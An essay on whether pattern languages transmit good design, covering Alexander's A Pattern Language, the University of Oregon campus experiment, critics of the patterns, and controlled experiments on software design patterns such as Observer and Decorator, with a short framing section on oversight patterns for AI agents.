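# Can pattern languages pass on safe designs for human-AI systems?

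## What is a pattern language, and what is it supposed to do?

A pattern language is a set of named design solutions, linked so that using one leads the designer to others that complete it. Each entry, called a pattern, describes a recurring problem, the setting in which it arises, and a solution that a designer can adapt. The architect Christopher Alexander coined the term and popularized it with *A Pattern Language* (1977), a book of 253 patterns that he wrote with Sara Ishikawa, Murray Silverstein and other colleagues. Programmers took up the idea in the late 1980s, followed by interface designers and security engineers. Several groups now publish patterns for AI agents and for the people who supervise them.

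Alexander and his coauthors wanted each pattern to give the core of a solution and leave the rest to the builder, who could then use it "a million times over, without ever doing it the same way twice". Steenson (2010) quotes this phrase in an article on why interaction designers like the idea, and adds that people without design training can use the book, *A Pattern Language*. Its patterns run from large to small, beginning with Independent Regions and ending with Things from Your Life. *An Introduction to A Pattern Language, the Book*, on the website named after it, divides the patterns into three parts. The first covers towns and communities, which nobody can build all at once and which have to grow piece by piece. The second covers buildings and the spaces between them, which a person or a small group can build all at once, and the third covers the details of construction.

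### One pattern, part by part

*Christopher Alexander* (Lea, 1994), which introduces programmers to the architect's work, lists five parts of an entry: name, example, context, problem and solution. Those parts also contain the forces, meaning the competing demands that the solution has to balance, and links to larger and smaller patterns.

Pattern 159, Alexander's *Light on Two Sides of Every Room* (1977), has all of this. Its name describes the solution, which Lea finds is usual. The context, which comes next, is that the builder has already placed the major rooms, using larger patterns such as Wings of Light (107) and Long Thin House (109), and must now fix the exact line of the building's edge. The problem is stated as a claim about behaviour: people who have a choice drift towards rooms with daylight from two sides and leave the others empty. The solution follows the word "Therefore"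 and is to give every room outdoor space on at least two sides and put windows in both of those walls.

Most of the entry is explanation. In a room with windows on one side, the light falls off steeply towards the back, and the wall beside the window looks dark against the bright sky. This glare makes it hard to read small expressions on people's faces. A second window lights the wall around the first and softens the contrast. Alexander cites a building-research text on lighting for this part of the argument, and he criticises the lighting in Le Corbusier's apartment block in Marseilles, where long, narrow flats get all their light from one end.

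The forces conflict because light on two sides is easy to provide in a small house, with a room at each corner, but awkward in a large building, where the architect has to "wrinkle the edge". Too much wrinkling spoils the outdoor space and makes the roof very hard to build, so the entry allows exceptions. A room no more than about eight feet deep can have two windows side by side in one wall instead. A deeper room can work with a very high ceiling, white walls and tall windows in deep reveals, though Alexander warns that this is hard to get right. The entry ends with links to smaller patterns, among them Window Place (180) and Deep Reveals (223), which cover what each window looks onto and how it sits in the wall.

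The evidence for the behavioural claim is thin, and Alexander himself calls the experiments "rather informal". Over several years, he and his colleagues checked in whatever building they were in whether people avoided rooms with light from only one side, and asked friends what they thought. He invites readers who find this haphazard to keep the pattern in mind and look at rooms for themselves. This is a poor test, because anyone who follows it knows beforehand which rooms are supposed to be unpleasant. The book's introduction does describe all 253 patterns as hypotheses, and each carries between zero and two stars to show how much faith the authors had in it.

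### What a pattern is not

In *The Timeless Way of Building* (1979), Alexander calls each pattern a "three-part rule" that relates a context, a problem and a solution (the passage is reproduced in lecture slides from Carleton University). An ordinary building rule gives only the solution. A builder given only the rule "Every room must have windows in two walls" can't know that a shallow room can do without the second window, or that the purpose is to get rid of glare. A checklist item contains even less. An inspector with only "Windows in two walls?" on the form has to tick the box even if the second window is a slit facing a brick wall.

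Some advocates have overstated the difference between patterns and guidelines. Dearden and Finlay (2006), in *Pattern Languages in HCI*, reviewed the use of patterns in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems. They checked seven distinctions that advocates had claimed for patterns against four other kinds of design advice. Patterns differed clearly from style guides, which apply to one environment or product family, and from heuristics, which name a desirable property without giving a particular solution. They differed less from guidelines, which also come at various levels of detail and give some rationale. But guidelines do not state the problem they address, only some list exceptions, and their examples are usually imaginary, whereas those in patterns come from real systems. Pattern writers also have to describe the settings in which their advice holds,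 so a pattern with a careless context section is little more than a long guideline.

A reusable component, such as a prefabricated window or a library of code, goes into every new project more or less unchanged. According to Lea, Alexander criticised modern architecture partly for its standardised components that suit no particular use, and offered patterns as an alternative. Software toolmakers have since tried to build patterns into programming tools, which nearly turns them back into components. Dearden and Finlay object that such a tool supplies the solution without the advice on when to use it.

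Links between patterns distinguish a pattern language from a pattern catalogue, where a designer can pick out entries singly. Alexander writes, in a passage reproduced in Carleton University's *Pattern Language Cont'd*, that the connections are "almost as much a part of the language as the patterns themselves". Dearden and Finlay trace the connections of the Street Café pattern, which begins with larger patterns to which a café contributes, such as Identifiable Neighbourhood and Small Public Squares, and ends with smaller ones that help to make the café work, such as Opening to the Street and Different Chairs. Gamma, Helm, Johnson and Vlissides call their "Gang of Four" book, the best-known software collection, a catalogue.

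Dearden and Finlay point out that "context" covers both the conditions in which a solution works and the pattern's position among the larger patterns that lead to it. In tightly linked languages, the written context often gives only the position, and the designer must decide at the start whether the whole language applies. Someone who takes a single pattern from such a language can therefore lose the conditions for its use without noticing.

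Alexander thought a pattern language as a whole mattered more than its individual patterns. *The Origins of Pattern Theory* (Alexander, 1996), a speech to a software conference, describes how he and his colleagues tested a draft language for a university campus by asking people to design campuses with it on paper and checking whether the results were coherent. Many draft languages failed because, although they contained good ideas, the designs they produced were still fragmented. He told the programmers that, as far as an outsider could judge, they had adopted a useful format for exchanging "fragmentary, atomic, ideas about programming", but he had seen little sign that their patterns worked together to produce coherent designs.

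### Four claims for patterns

Advocates make at least four claims for patterns, and often run them together.

The oldest hope for patterns is that they pass expert knowledge to novices. *An Introduction to A Pattern Language, the Book*, on the book's website, describes its patterns as a "collective memory" of things that work, and Lea stresses that the entries are for everyone who takes part in a project, not only trained designers. Dearden and Finlay quote software writers who hoped for the same, one of whom expected patterns to help less experienced developers produce good designs faster. Another of these writers, Marshall Cline, recommended patterns for teaching novices in 1996, but thought that designers must know them by heart because they have no time to look things up while working. If he was right, a novice who only has a catalogue of patterns is much worse off than an expert who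 has memorized them.

Patterns are also supposed to give people a shared vocabulary. Two designers who both know pattern 159 can settle many questions by naming it, and a family and its builder can often hold a discussion using only the names of Alexander's patterns. Programmers valued pattern names as technical shorthand among themselves, while interface designers hoped patterns would give specialists and users a common language.

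A much stronger claim is that patterns improve the finished design. Alexander meant this in a moral sense. He wanted buildings that made people "more whole in themselves", and he asked the programmers whether their patterns did anything comparable for human life or only made programs technically better. Software authors have mostly meant that patterns make programs easier to change, reuse or maintain.

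The last claim is that patterns let users take part in design. Alexander held that a building can hardly suit its users unless they design it, and the University of Oregon adopted patterns for its campus planning partly on that principle. But presenting advice to users as a pattern may make it harder for them to take part. Dearden and Finlay report early results from their own work with users, some of whom gave advice more authority than it deserved because it came as a pattern. They recommend that users be free to rewrite the patterns. The Harvard Graduate School of Design's *A Pattern Language* (2019), a guide to the book of that name, likewise presents the book's solutions as advice to adapt, not all of it useful in every home or town.

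The four claims need different evidence. Testing whether patterns teach requires comparing novices who have them with novices who have some other form of advice. Testing for a shared vocabulary requires checking whether people understand each other, and testing for participation requires checking who made the decisions. Neither of these last two tests directly measures the quality of the result, since a team can talk fluently in pattern names and still build something bad. In 2006, Dearden and Finlay found little evaluation of any of these claims and no study that compared patterns with another kind of design advice, even though a main argument for patterns was that they were better than other advice.

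### How authors find patterns and review them

Pattern authors usually look for solutions in existing practice, which they call mining, rather than inventing them. Dearden and Finlay summarise Alexander's procedure as finding places with a certain quality of life, then looking for features that all the good solutions to a problem shared and the poor ones lacked. Checking the poor solutions is important because a feature found in every good room may also be found in every bad one. Alexander acknowledged in 1996 that, although he and his colleagues tested patterns continuously, their judgement of which places had life was intuitive and "not very rigorous" during the years they spent writing the book.

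In software, the usual standard became the "rule of three", which requires an author to show three known and clearly different instances of a pattern. Riehle, Harutyunyan and Barcomb (2021), in *Pattern Discovery and Validation Using Scientific Research Methods*, call this convenience sampling, because authors support a general claim with the cases they have at hand. The rule also omits Alexander's comparison with poor solutions. Three successful systems that share a feature show that it is compatible with success, but not how many failed systems also had it. Dearden and Finlay raise a related complaint from critics, that many interface patterns record what is common and not necessarily what is good.

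Once an author has written a pattern, it goes to a writers' workshop, a format borrowed from creative writing. The Hillside Group, which holds the trademark of the PLoP pattern conferences, describes a session of about an hour. The author reads out a favourite paragraph and then stays silent. One or two reviewers summarise the paper, and the group says what it liked, first about the content and then about the style. Reviewers then suggest improvements, each time stating a problem and a way to fix it. They refer to "the author" in the third person and avoid eye contact with the author. At the end, the author may ask what a comment meant but may not defend the paper, and the audience thanks the author.

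A workshop is a humane way to improve a piece of writing, and experienced reviewers can catch technical mistakes. But nobody there applies the pattern to a new case, and no observation made there could show that the solution fails. Riehle and colleagues conclude that such discussions "do not constitute technical validation" and that readers have little to go on except trust in the author. Richard Gabriel, who champions the format, has argued that workshops can count as a scientific method, but Riehle and colleagues reply that no one has evaluated them as one. Pattern mining and workshops produce expert testimony, which may be very good if the experts have seen many cases, including failures, but readers can't judge its quality from the text alone.

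A test of pattern 159 would compare how long people who knew nothing of the theory chose to stay in rooms alike in size, furniture and use, some with a second window and some without. Riehle and colleagues want pattern authors to work more like this, and to mark every pattern as proposed, evaluated or validated. They concede that testing every pattern is impractical, since a handbook may hold hundreds of practices and each is a separate hypothesis, so they would start with the patterns that have the most links to others. Their worked example, on managing software suppliers, is marked as proposed, the lowest of the three grades. *Patterns and their Umwelt*, written from inside the pattern community, also complains that hardly anyone uses, revises or critically examines the enormous body of patterns that pass through workshops and into print, though a few collections have done well.

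### Patterns for overseeing AI

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited human direction. It might read a bug report, edit the code, run the tests and install the repaired version. Human oversight means the ways people watch, correct or stop an AI system. One form is human in the loop, in which the system waits for a person's decision before continuing. Its most familiar pattern is the approval gate, where a person must approve certain kinds of action before an agent takes them, such as deleting files or making a payment.

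Organisations that use agents face many of the same oversight problems, and most have little experience to draw on. Patterns were meant for this situation. Oversight patterns might carry safety from one system to another, or organisations might copy the visible arrangement without the conditions that made it work. The weakness of expert testimony is a more serious problem here than it was in architecture. Someone who doubts pattern 159 can sit in the room and look at the faces across the table, but a supervisor who has approved a thousand actions without visible harm does not know whether the agent made no serious mistakes or some went unnoticed.

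## What happened when patterns were used to design buildings?

*A Pattern Language* won many more admirers among the public than among architects. Dawes and Ostwald (2017), in *Christopher Alexander's A Pattern Language*, note that several writers believe the book is the most widely read architectural treatise ever published, and that it is popular with people who design or build their own homes. Many architects rejected or ignored it, and most scholars who cite it only acknowledge that it exists. William Saunders, the editor of *Harvard Design Magazine*, complained in *The Nature of Order II* (2003) that thoughtful academics and practitioners had wrongly neglected Alexander's thinking for 20 years.

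One of the fullest records of patterns in use comes from a university campus. Homeowners who follow the book's advice, for example by adding a window seat, rarely publish the results.

### The Oregon Experiment

In 1970 the University of Oregon, in Eugene, chose Alexander's Center for Environmental Structure to help plan its campus. Earlier plans had been maps of a finished campus, and each had soon gone out of date. Alexander replaced the map with six principles, most of which Bryant (1994) describes in the magazine *Rain*. A student newspaper reported in October 1973 that planners had adopted the new approach, according to the university's timeline, *Campus Planning*. Alexander's book about it, *The Oregon Experiment*, came out in 1975.

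Organic order meant that the campus would take shape gradually, through many separate decisions. Participation meant that the students, faculty and staff who would use each building made those decisions, with help from architects. Piecemeal growth meant keeping most projects small, so that users could manage them and administrators would be less tempted to interfere. Patterns were design advice for people who had never designed anything. Anyone on campus could propose changes to the patterns at an annual public hearing, backed by stated observations and experiments. Diagnosis was a yearly poll of how people felt about nearly every part of the campus. Coordination meant making the separate projects fit together.

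The hearing and the poll would have provided a routine way to find out whether these patterns worked, which most published patterns lack.

Students and faculty designed and built an arts foundry as an early demonstration. Alexander helped with the trial projects and then left. Bob Harris, the dean of architecture, approved of his leaving, because if Alexander was the only architect who could make the experiment work, "it won't mean anything". Harris was right to judge a pattern language by whether people can use it without its author.

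Alexander returned in 1991 to design student housing and found that basic parts of the plan were missing. According to Bryant, the annual reviews and diagnoses had disappeared, and most people on campus did not know about the experiment. Campus planners blamed a lack of resources. Some patterns were still in use, and users still joined design groups and were mostly satisfied with them. But the users had no control. Their highest committee could only advise the president, and administrators had removed some projects from the process, including a riverfront research park. The campus also lost an inviting entrance, one of the experiment's early successes, because of where a donor chose to put a business school building.

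Bryant is a partisan witness. He had pressed the planning office to bring Alexander back, and he recalls in a later essay that he and Alexander went on to work together for several years. His account of the housing project is still worth telling because it includes a quarrel over a pattern.

The state had ordered the university to build the housing with borrowed money, so rents would be close to market rates. The university chose a site where low-income students were living in cheap wartime units, and then put some of those students in Alexander's user group. The students wanted the cheapest possible buildings, hoping to keep rents down. Alexander wanted buildings that would last a century and become very cheap to rent once the university had paid off the loan. He also resisted scattering small car parks across the site, because the access roads would have ruined much of the layout. People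 in the dispute, unaware that he had written the experiment's pattern calling for small car parks, told him that he was going against the experiment. The university publicly dismissed him, and the only part of his design it built was a group of 20 prototype flats, at about $40,000 each.

The people who quoted the pattern were using it to argue with an architect on equal terms, as patterns are supposed to let people do, though Bryant presents the quarrel as an abuse of the pattern. They didn't know the exceptions to the pattern's solution. Alexander had found many ways around the parking problem in the decades since he invented patterns, but by Bryant's account he never got the chance to explain them.

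### What Oregon kept

Small Parking Lots in Campus Core is still one of 69 patterns in the University of Oregon's *Patterns* (2025). The list is almost the same as in *Patterns* (2019), and people planning any construction project have to consider it. The user group picks out the relevant patterns and may write new ones. Some patterns must be on every project's list, and a design that leaves one out must be justified to the planning committee. The university also warns against reading patterns literally, and accepts that a pattern may identify a problem correctly but offer the wrong solution for a particular case. Alexander would have had an easier time in the 1990s if people had read the parking pattern this way.

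But the entries are much thinner than Alexander's. Most have a sentence or two on the problem and a few more on the solution, with little or no evidence. Accessible Green calls for at least 50,000 square feet of green space within 600 feet of every building, on the grounds that even a fairly short distance discourages people from visiting. It gives no source for either figure, so a user group that wanted to use different numbers would have no basis for choosing them.

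The University of Oregon (2025) reaffirms all six principles in the introduction to its current Campus Plan. Its procedures, most of which are in *Process and Participation* (2025), are a better guide to what has survived.

| Principle | Current practice | Compared with the original plan |
|---|---|---|
| Organic order | The plan is a process, with no fixed map of the finished campus | Kept |
| Participation | A committee chair appoints a user group for each major project, and the president has the final say | Much weaker |
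| Piecemeal growth | Small projects continue, but state funding tends to favour large buildings | Weaker |
| Patterns | Projects must consider the list, and substantive changes to it require a public hearing | List kept, annual review gone |
| Diagnosis | Planning staff study parts of the campus periodically, and each project includes a study of its site | Kept without the yearly poll |
| Coordination | A campus-wide committee reviews projects and advises the president | Kept, and now dominant |

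Alexander wanted users to make "all decisions about what to build, and how to build it". The university now bases planning decisions primarily on its overall objectives and only secondarily on departments' concerns. The president can place a project on "Track C", typically because it is off campus or a private body controls it. The president then helps decide whether the planning committee reviews the project, and has the final word on which patterns apply. Bryant, who became a voting member of that committee in 2018, writes that executives can put up Track C buildings without advice or consent, though the written rules call for some input from the expected users.

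*45 Years of Patterns at the University of Oregon* (2018), a blog post by someone who attended the talk, reports a more favourable account that Chris Ramey, the former University Architect, gave campus planning staff in 2018. Ramey, who had overseen more than $1 billion of construction in 28 years, judged the buildings produced by the university's pattern-based process uniformly better than those of the 1950s to 1970s. Ramey's favourite example was a 2009 education building whose architects took the "hearth" pattern literally and put a domestic fireplace in a large lounge. Students from other departments now compete for the seats. Ramey also conceded that donors can force the university into decisions, and that critics think the process is slow and discourages bold design.

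The two accounts disagree about the Knight Library, which the university extended in the 1990s. Its users had found the old building confusing, and wrote patterns called "one building" and "no maps needed" for the extension. Bryant thought the result was so bad that the planners must have ignored Alexander's plan, and he compared its long entrance corridor to the inside of a submarine. Nobody seems to have checked whether visitors got lost less often.

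Without that sort of evidence, or a similar campus planned in another way, the Oregon case can't show whether patterns produce better buildings. Ramey's comparison with older buildings doesn't separate the effect of the patterns from the effects of changes in budgets, architects and taste. Bryant and the university's documents largely agree on a narrower conclusion, which the case does support, that a list of patterns can survive for half a century without most of the arrangements meant to correct and enforce it. Keeping a list takes little effort and reduces no one's power, whereas yearly polls take staff time and real control by users would have limited the president's authority.

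### The critics and the replies

Dawes and Ostwald collected 28 published criticisms of Alexander's work of the 1970s. They classed four as criticisms of the ideas behind the theory, 15 of its development and documentation, and nine of its results. They judged that only two apply to pattern languages as such, namely that patterns may be impossible to test rigorously and that a language is cumbersome to use. They traced nearly all the others to Alexander's personal beliefs, especially his conviction that there is one right way to build.

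This is encouraging for people who write patterns in other fields, though perhaps less than it looks. Dawes and Ostwald acknowledge that the links they draw between criticisms are interpretive. They also call the two general criticisms speculative, but if the first is correct, it matters more than most of the other 26 together, because nobody could then tell a good pattern from a bad one.

Several critics found the evidence for individual patterns superficial or pseudo-scientific. Kim Dovey, one of the more sympathetic, pointed out that "empirical" can refer either to experiment and systematic observation or to practical experience. Alexander wanted the authority of scientific evidence but mostly offered practical experience. He also never showed that places with more of his patterns are better than places with fewer. Testing the patterns is hard because the largest would require a different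 economy and the smaller ones depend on each other.

Alexander answered that science consists of figuring out how something works, and that footnotes, references and formal findings are only its trappings. Mehaffy (2023), an urbanist who writes pattern languages himself, defends him on other grounds in *Patterns of Growth*. He stresses that Alexander's book offered its patterns as hypotheses and asked readers to improve them. But readers treated the 253 patterns as final, and copyright discouraged anyone from republishing them in revised form. So a pattern such as South Facing Outdoors stayed in print unchanged, although it is wrong for the southern hemisphere. This is a fair defence of the book's intentions, but it doesn't supply the missing tests. The best-known attempt to test even one of the patterns, by Kaplan and colleagues, dates from 1987.

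A second group of objections concerns determinism, the belief that the form of a place fixes how people feel and behave in it. Alexander held that good places make people whole and bad ones make them sick, and assumed that different people respond to a place in much the same way. Critics replied that responses also depend on upbringing and culture. Their best example is a social housing project in Lima, where Alexander used his pattern Bed Alcoves (188). The critic Geoffrey Broadbent described the results as "stuffy, claustrophobic little cells", and residents preferred the better-ventilated bedrooms of traditional shanties.

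Alexander told Bryant that people share about 90% of their feelings about places and differ in only about 10%, and that critics had these proportions backwards. Mehaffy answers the related complaint that patterns are too prescriptive by arguing that living things also grow according to rules, and that these rules produce enormous variety. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks rules must lead to uniform buildings, but it doesn't show why a family in Lima should like a bed alcove.

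Critics also disliked Alexander's preachy tone. His books look like bibles, make sweeping statements and call unconventional contemporary architecture absurd, and he dismissed people with other tastes as brainwashed. In his defence, the preface to *A Pattern Language* calls it only "one possible pattern language". Dawes and Ostwald list Ritu Bhatt among the critics on this point, but Bhatt also saw an advantage in the tone. It makes the book read like a self-help manual, which gives amateurs confidence and may partly explain its popularity. But it also alienated the architects Alexander needed to guide those amateurs.

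An exchange in the magazine *Architectural Record* shows how badly the two sides got on, with Alexander treating even an admirer of his early work as an enemy. In May 2002 Saunders reviewed *A Pattern Language* together with Alexander's new book, *The Phenomenon of Life*. He admired the early work but called the new book "full of contradictions, foggy generalities", according to *Architecture's Irascible Reformer*, a press profile from 2003. He also objected that Alexander promised freedom through obedience to his own rules. The magazine printed a shortened reply that December. In the full text, *The Nature of Order* (2016), Alexander accuses Saunders of ignoring the book's argument and evidence in order to stop architects from reading it, and suggests that it might burst the bubble of an architecture that scams the public. Saunders answered that one of his two main points had been that the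 profession was wrong to neglect Alexander.

The dispute was partly about whether anyone can measure the quality that patterns are meant to produce. Alexander called it the "quality without a name" and insisted that it was objective and precise, even though no word captured it. Jean-Pierre Protzen, a colleague at Berkeley, pointed out a loophole in the claim that each pattern contains only what is essential "if you really want to solve the problem". Alexander could dismiss any successful design that broke a pattern by saying that it had not really solved the problem.

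In his reply to Saunders, Alexander claims 27 years of carefully recorded observation and says that the degree of life in a building is an observable fact. Mehaffy adds that the 15 geometric properties in Alexander's later theory correspond to known kinds of symmetry, such as scaling symmetry for "Levels of Scale". But renaming a property doesn't give two observers a way to score a building and get the same number.

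Alexander himself made the most damaging judgement of the patterns. In a talk that Mehaffy quotes, he said he had expected ordinary people who used them to produce something beautiful. Some of what they made was lovely and very helpful to them, he said, but the buildings "were not really beautiful". He decided that the patterns included too little about geometry and spent some 25 years on a new theory. The patterns had failed by his own standard of beauty, though a sceptic may doubt that this standard was objective.

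Mehaffy gives three reasons why patterns did so much worse in architecture than in software. The book came to be treated as a fixed classic, its authors and the profession were hostile to each other, and architects and planners never understood the science of complex systems. The last reason persuades only those who already think Alexander was right. Mehaffy also mentions a simpler reason in passing, that faults in software often show up quickly. A badly planned courtyard can stay empty for decades without anyone asking which pattern caused the problem.

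### Whether patterns still work together

Some of Alexander's patterns contradict each other, according to Protzen and Saunders, and Dawes and Ostwald note that he gave designers no guidance on which should take precedence. Puni, a student at the University of British Columbia, had studied the general problem of combining patterns before the book was published. In *An evaluation of patterns* (1973), Puni suspected that patterns designed in isolation might stop serving their purpose when combined, and tested this on Acadia Park, a group of housing clusters for married students on the university's campus.

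The architects of Acadia Park had designed it conventionally, without patterns, so Puni first extracted an inventory of outdoor patterns from the finished design. Puni then hypothesized how residents would behave if each pattern worked as intended. For three weeks Puni recorded what people did outdoors and who they were, and compared the records with the hypotheses.

Some patterns failed to achieve their original purpose when combined with others. How much people used a place depended partly on how its pattern was arranged relative to others, and where two patterns overlapped, new tendencies appeared that neither pattern was designed to handle, so checking each pattern separately isn't enough.

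Puni supplied both the patterns and their purposes, and had no site where the same patterns stood alone. If residents ignored a place, Puni could not be sure whether the combination had spoiled it, the pattern had been poor from the start, or the prediction was wrong. Three weeks is also a short time to watch outdoor life, which changes with the seasons.

Still, Puni stated in advance what people would do if a pattern worked, which critics said Alexander had not done. The method needs little more than a notebook and patience, and it would work just as well on buildings designed with patterns from the start. Puni wanted this kind of follow-up to become a normal part of design, and warned that without it architects and users would stop understanding each other.

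## Do design patterns improve software?

Puni wanted designers to predict what people would do if a pattern worked, and then check. Software researchers began doing this in the late 1990s, with comparison groups, recorded times and professional programmers. Patterns have been tested much more fairly in software than in architecture, but the tests cover only some patterns and their results conflict.

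### How patterns reached programmers

The first software patterns followed Alexander's principle that people should design what they use. In 1987, the American programmers Kent Beck and Ward Cunningham wrote five short patterns for arranging windows and menus on a screen, and asked representatives of a program's future users to design its interface with these patterns.

A conference, a book and a website then spread the idea among programmers. The first Pattern Languages of Programs (PLoP) conference met in 1994, and the Gang of Four book, *Design Patterns*, came out at the end of that year. In 1995 Cunningham opened the first wiki, a website that any visitor can edit, so that programmers could collect patterns and improve each other's. Copyright had discouraged this kind of open revision for Alexander's own book.

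The Gang of Four wrote their 23 patterns for object-oriented programs, which programmers build from units called objects. Each object holds data and the operations that work on it, and code called a class defines each kind of object. Most of the patterns are meant to make programs flexible, so that a programmer can add a feature later without rewriting existing code. Many of the solutions were already in use before the Gang of Four published their book. *Two Controlled Experiments Assessing the Usefulness of Design Pattern Information* (Prechelt, Unger and colleagues, 1997) cites a count in which 66% of the classes in NeXTstep 2 took part in some pattern. That operating system dates from 1990, before the book came out, so its programmers can't have learned the patterns from it.

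By 1997, user participation had dropped out of the case for design patterns. That year Prechelt and colleagues listed the main advantages that pattern authors claimed, none of which mentioned users: higher productivity and quality, faster learning for novices, better practice even among experts, and easier communication between developers. The reason was probably practical rather than a deliberate rejection of Alexander's politics. A resident can judge a window seat by sitting in it, but someone who uses a banking program never sees how its classes fit together. The Gang of Four expected even programmers to be proficient in an object-oriented language before reading their book, as Zhang (2011) notes in *An Empirical Assessment of the Software Design Pattern Concept*.

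### The Observer pattern

Observer, one of the 23, keeps several parts of a program up to date when something changes. Suppose a program receives a stream of stock trades and shows them in several windows. In a simple design, the code that receives the trades updates each window by name, so a programmer has to edit that code to add another window. With Observer, each window registers through an operation called "subscribe". When a trade arrives, the receiving code notifies every subscriber, and it doesn't depend on how many there are or what they do with the trade. Windows can subscribe or unsubscribe while the program is running.

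The forces here are flexibility and simplicity. In the simple version, a reader can see at once which windows get the data, whereas in the Observer version the reader has to work out how and where windows subscribe. The Gang of Four recommend the pattern when the programmer can't know in advance how many objects will need updating. A program that will only ever have two windows doesn't meet this condition, so Observer only makes it longer and harder to read.

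### Patterns against simpler code

Programmers who have just learned a pattern may be tempted to use it even when the program doesn't need it. Prechelt, Unger and colleagues, in *A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance Comparing Design Patterns to Simpler Solutions* (2001), set out to measure how much harder this makes the code for the next person to change. In November 1997 they recruited 29 engineers at sd&m, a software company in Munich. The engineers had about four years of professional experience on average, and roughly half knew something about patterns.

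The researchers wrote four small programs, each in two versions that did the same job. One version used patterns that were more powerful than the job required, and the other used something simpler. On the first morning, each engineer changed the pattern version of one program and the simpler version of another. The engineers took a course on patterns that afternoon and the next morning, then changed the other two programs, again one of each kind. They knew the experiment was about how useful patterns are, but not that the programs came in two versions. They read printed code and wrote their changes by hand.

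Most of the engineers misunderstood one of the nine tasks because its instructions were unclear, so the researchers discarded that task. The table gives the average times in minutes for the other eight, with error counts where they matter.

| Pattern | Task | With the pattern | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Show a second window | 46.6 before the course, 20 after | 18.5 before, 16.2 after |
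| Observer | Allow new windows while the program runs | 15.3 | 21.4 |
| Visitor | Work out the value of a logical formula | 47.1 before, 42.4 after | 52.2 before, 29.5 after |
| Decorator | Add error correction to a communication channel | 28.8, no errors | 46.2, errors by 13 of 15 engineers |
| Decorator | Find out when a channel cannot reset | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Decorator | Create a channel with compression and encryption | 6.4, 6 of 14 wrong | 3, none wrong |
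| Abstract Factory | Add a plotter to a graphics program | 37.5 | 32 |
| Composite | Predict what a series of commands will draw | 13.6 | 17.2 |

Before the course, engineers with the Observer version took two and a half times as long to add a window as those with the simple version. The course removed most of this difference. The second Observer task required the flexibility that the pattern provides, so engineers who had it only needed to notice that the program could already do the task. Prechelt and colleagues call this comparison unfair, but it allows a rough calculation. For trained engineers, Observer added about four minutes to the first task and saved about six on the second, so it was worth having if somebody eventually needed the flexibility. For untrained engineers, it added 28 minutes and saved the same six.

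The Decorator pattern did best. It made the program easier to extend, though harder to use. The pattern wraps an object in layers that each add one function, such as encryption. Engineers using it could add error correction by writing a new layer and leaving the rest alone, while engineers with the simple version had to change several places and usually got at least one wrong. But to create a channel with both compression and encryption, engineers using Decorator had to nest the layers in the right order, and 6 of 14 failed.

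The Visitor pattern puts an operation that has to run on many kinds of object in a separate object, which visits each of them in turn. Prechelt and colleagues judged its effect neutral, which is too favorable. Before the course there was no significant difference, perhaps because engineers copied an existing Visitor without trying to understand it. After the course, engineers took 30% less time with the simple version, a significant difference. The differences in the last two rows of the table are small enough to be chance.

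Prechelt and colleagues conclude that patterns had a positive effect in most of the nine tasks. They count a tie as positive because the program gains flexibility with no downside. By a stricter count, patterns clearly helped in two of the eight tasks they analysed, including the unfair one, and clearly hurt in two. They also advise programmers who are in doubt to use the pattern, because unexpected requirements often turn up. The experiment deliberately excluded unexpected requirements, so this advice, which may well be sound, is not a finding.

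Engineers often worked faster on a program with patterns if they understood those particular patterns. Prechelt and colleagues infer that patterns may become less useful once there are too many for programmers to know them all. This conclusion is less prominent than their others, but it matters more to anyone compiling a catalogue.

### Labelling the patterns

A pattern in someone else's code can only help a programmer who recognises it. In two experiments in 1997, Prechelt and colleagues tested whether labelling the patterns helps. The participants were 74 students in Karlsruhe and 22 in St. Louis, all of whom had taken a course that covered patterns. Each student worked on two programs that contained patterns and already had thorough comments (notes in the code for human readers). In one of the two programs, the researchers had added 10 to 22 lines of comments naming the patterns.

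On a program for handling tree-shaped data, 15 of the 38 Karlsruhe students with labels solved the key task completely, compared with 7 of the 36 without. In St. Louis, labels made no difference to the quality of the answers, but students with them took 52 minutes on average, while those without took 67.5. On the second program, a phone book that used Observer, labels saved the Karlsruhe students about six minutes out of 58. Hardly anyone in St. Louis solved that task, with or without labels.

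The St. Louis students had never built an Observer, and their program contained no similar example to copy. Prechelt and colleagues suggest that labels might be worthless in that situation. A pattern's name is shorthand for something the reader has already learned, so readers who don't know the pattern can't learn it from the name.

These effects are modest, and most only just reach or just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiments also can't show that patterns are better than other designs, because both versions of each program contained the same patterns. There was no placebo either, such as a few lines of equally useful comments that didn't mention patterns. Still, the labels take very little effort to add, and they did no clear harm in any comparison.

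### Repeating the Munich experiment

The engineers in Munich could not run their code. Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues (2004), in *A Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs*, repeated the experiment in Norway with the same four programs and a real programming environment. They paid 44 participants, of whom 39 were professionals from 11 companies and five were students. Walter Tichy, who had also worked on the Munich experiment, taught the same course. The system saved a copy of the code each time a participant tried to compile it, so the researchers could follow how people worked as well as what they handed in.

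The Observer result reversed after the course. Participants with Observer then took 48% less time to add a window than those with the simple version, and 72% less on the second task. The 48% figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from no reduction to 73%. Even before the course, Observer barely slowed participants, apart from one who failed to understand the pattern and built an equivalent from scratch.

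The Visitor pattern did far worse than in Munich. The code contained two working Visitors as examples, but only 3 of 12 participants used the pattern before the course. After the course, which participants rated above four out of five, 4 of 10 used it, and only one of those four succeeded. The rest put their changes directly into the classes that the Visitor was supposed to leave untouched. Their programs still contained a Visitor, but the new code bypassed it, so someone who checked only whether the pattern was present would have found nothing wrong.

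Decorator again led to more correct solutions, and after the course it roughly halved the time participants took. With Abstract Factory, an object that creates matching sets of other objects, participants took 62% longer after the course than before. Vokáč and colleagues had expected the course to help. They conclude that patterns are neither good nor bad in general and have to suit both the problem and the people.

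Krein, Pratt and colleagues (2011), in *Design Patterns in Software Maintenance*, called the Norwegian results "remarkably (though not surprisingly) different" from the original ones. They were taking part in a joint replication, in which several universities ran the same experiment separately and pooled their data. The plan, Freie Universität Berlin's *Replication of "PatMain"*, cut the four programs to two, leaving out the Observer program as "relatively uninteresting" and the Visitor program because the pattern was too difficult. This made the experiment easier to run, but the replication could not settle the contradiction over Observer or show whether the trouble with Visitor was general.

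The first results were poor. FORRT's *A controlled experiment in maintenance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two mixed outcomes and one failure. At Brigham Young University, Krein and colleagues partly confirmed and partly contradicted the original results, and wrote that "the patterns question remains wide open". The Berlin group's only significant result was that people extended the graphics program faster without the pattern.

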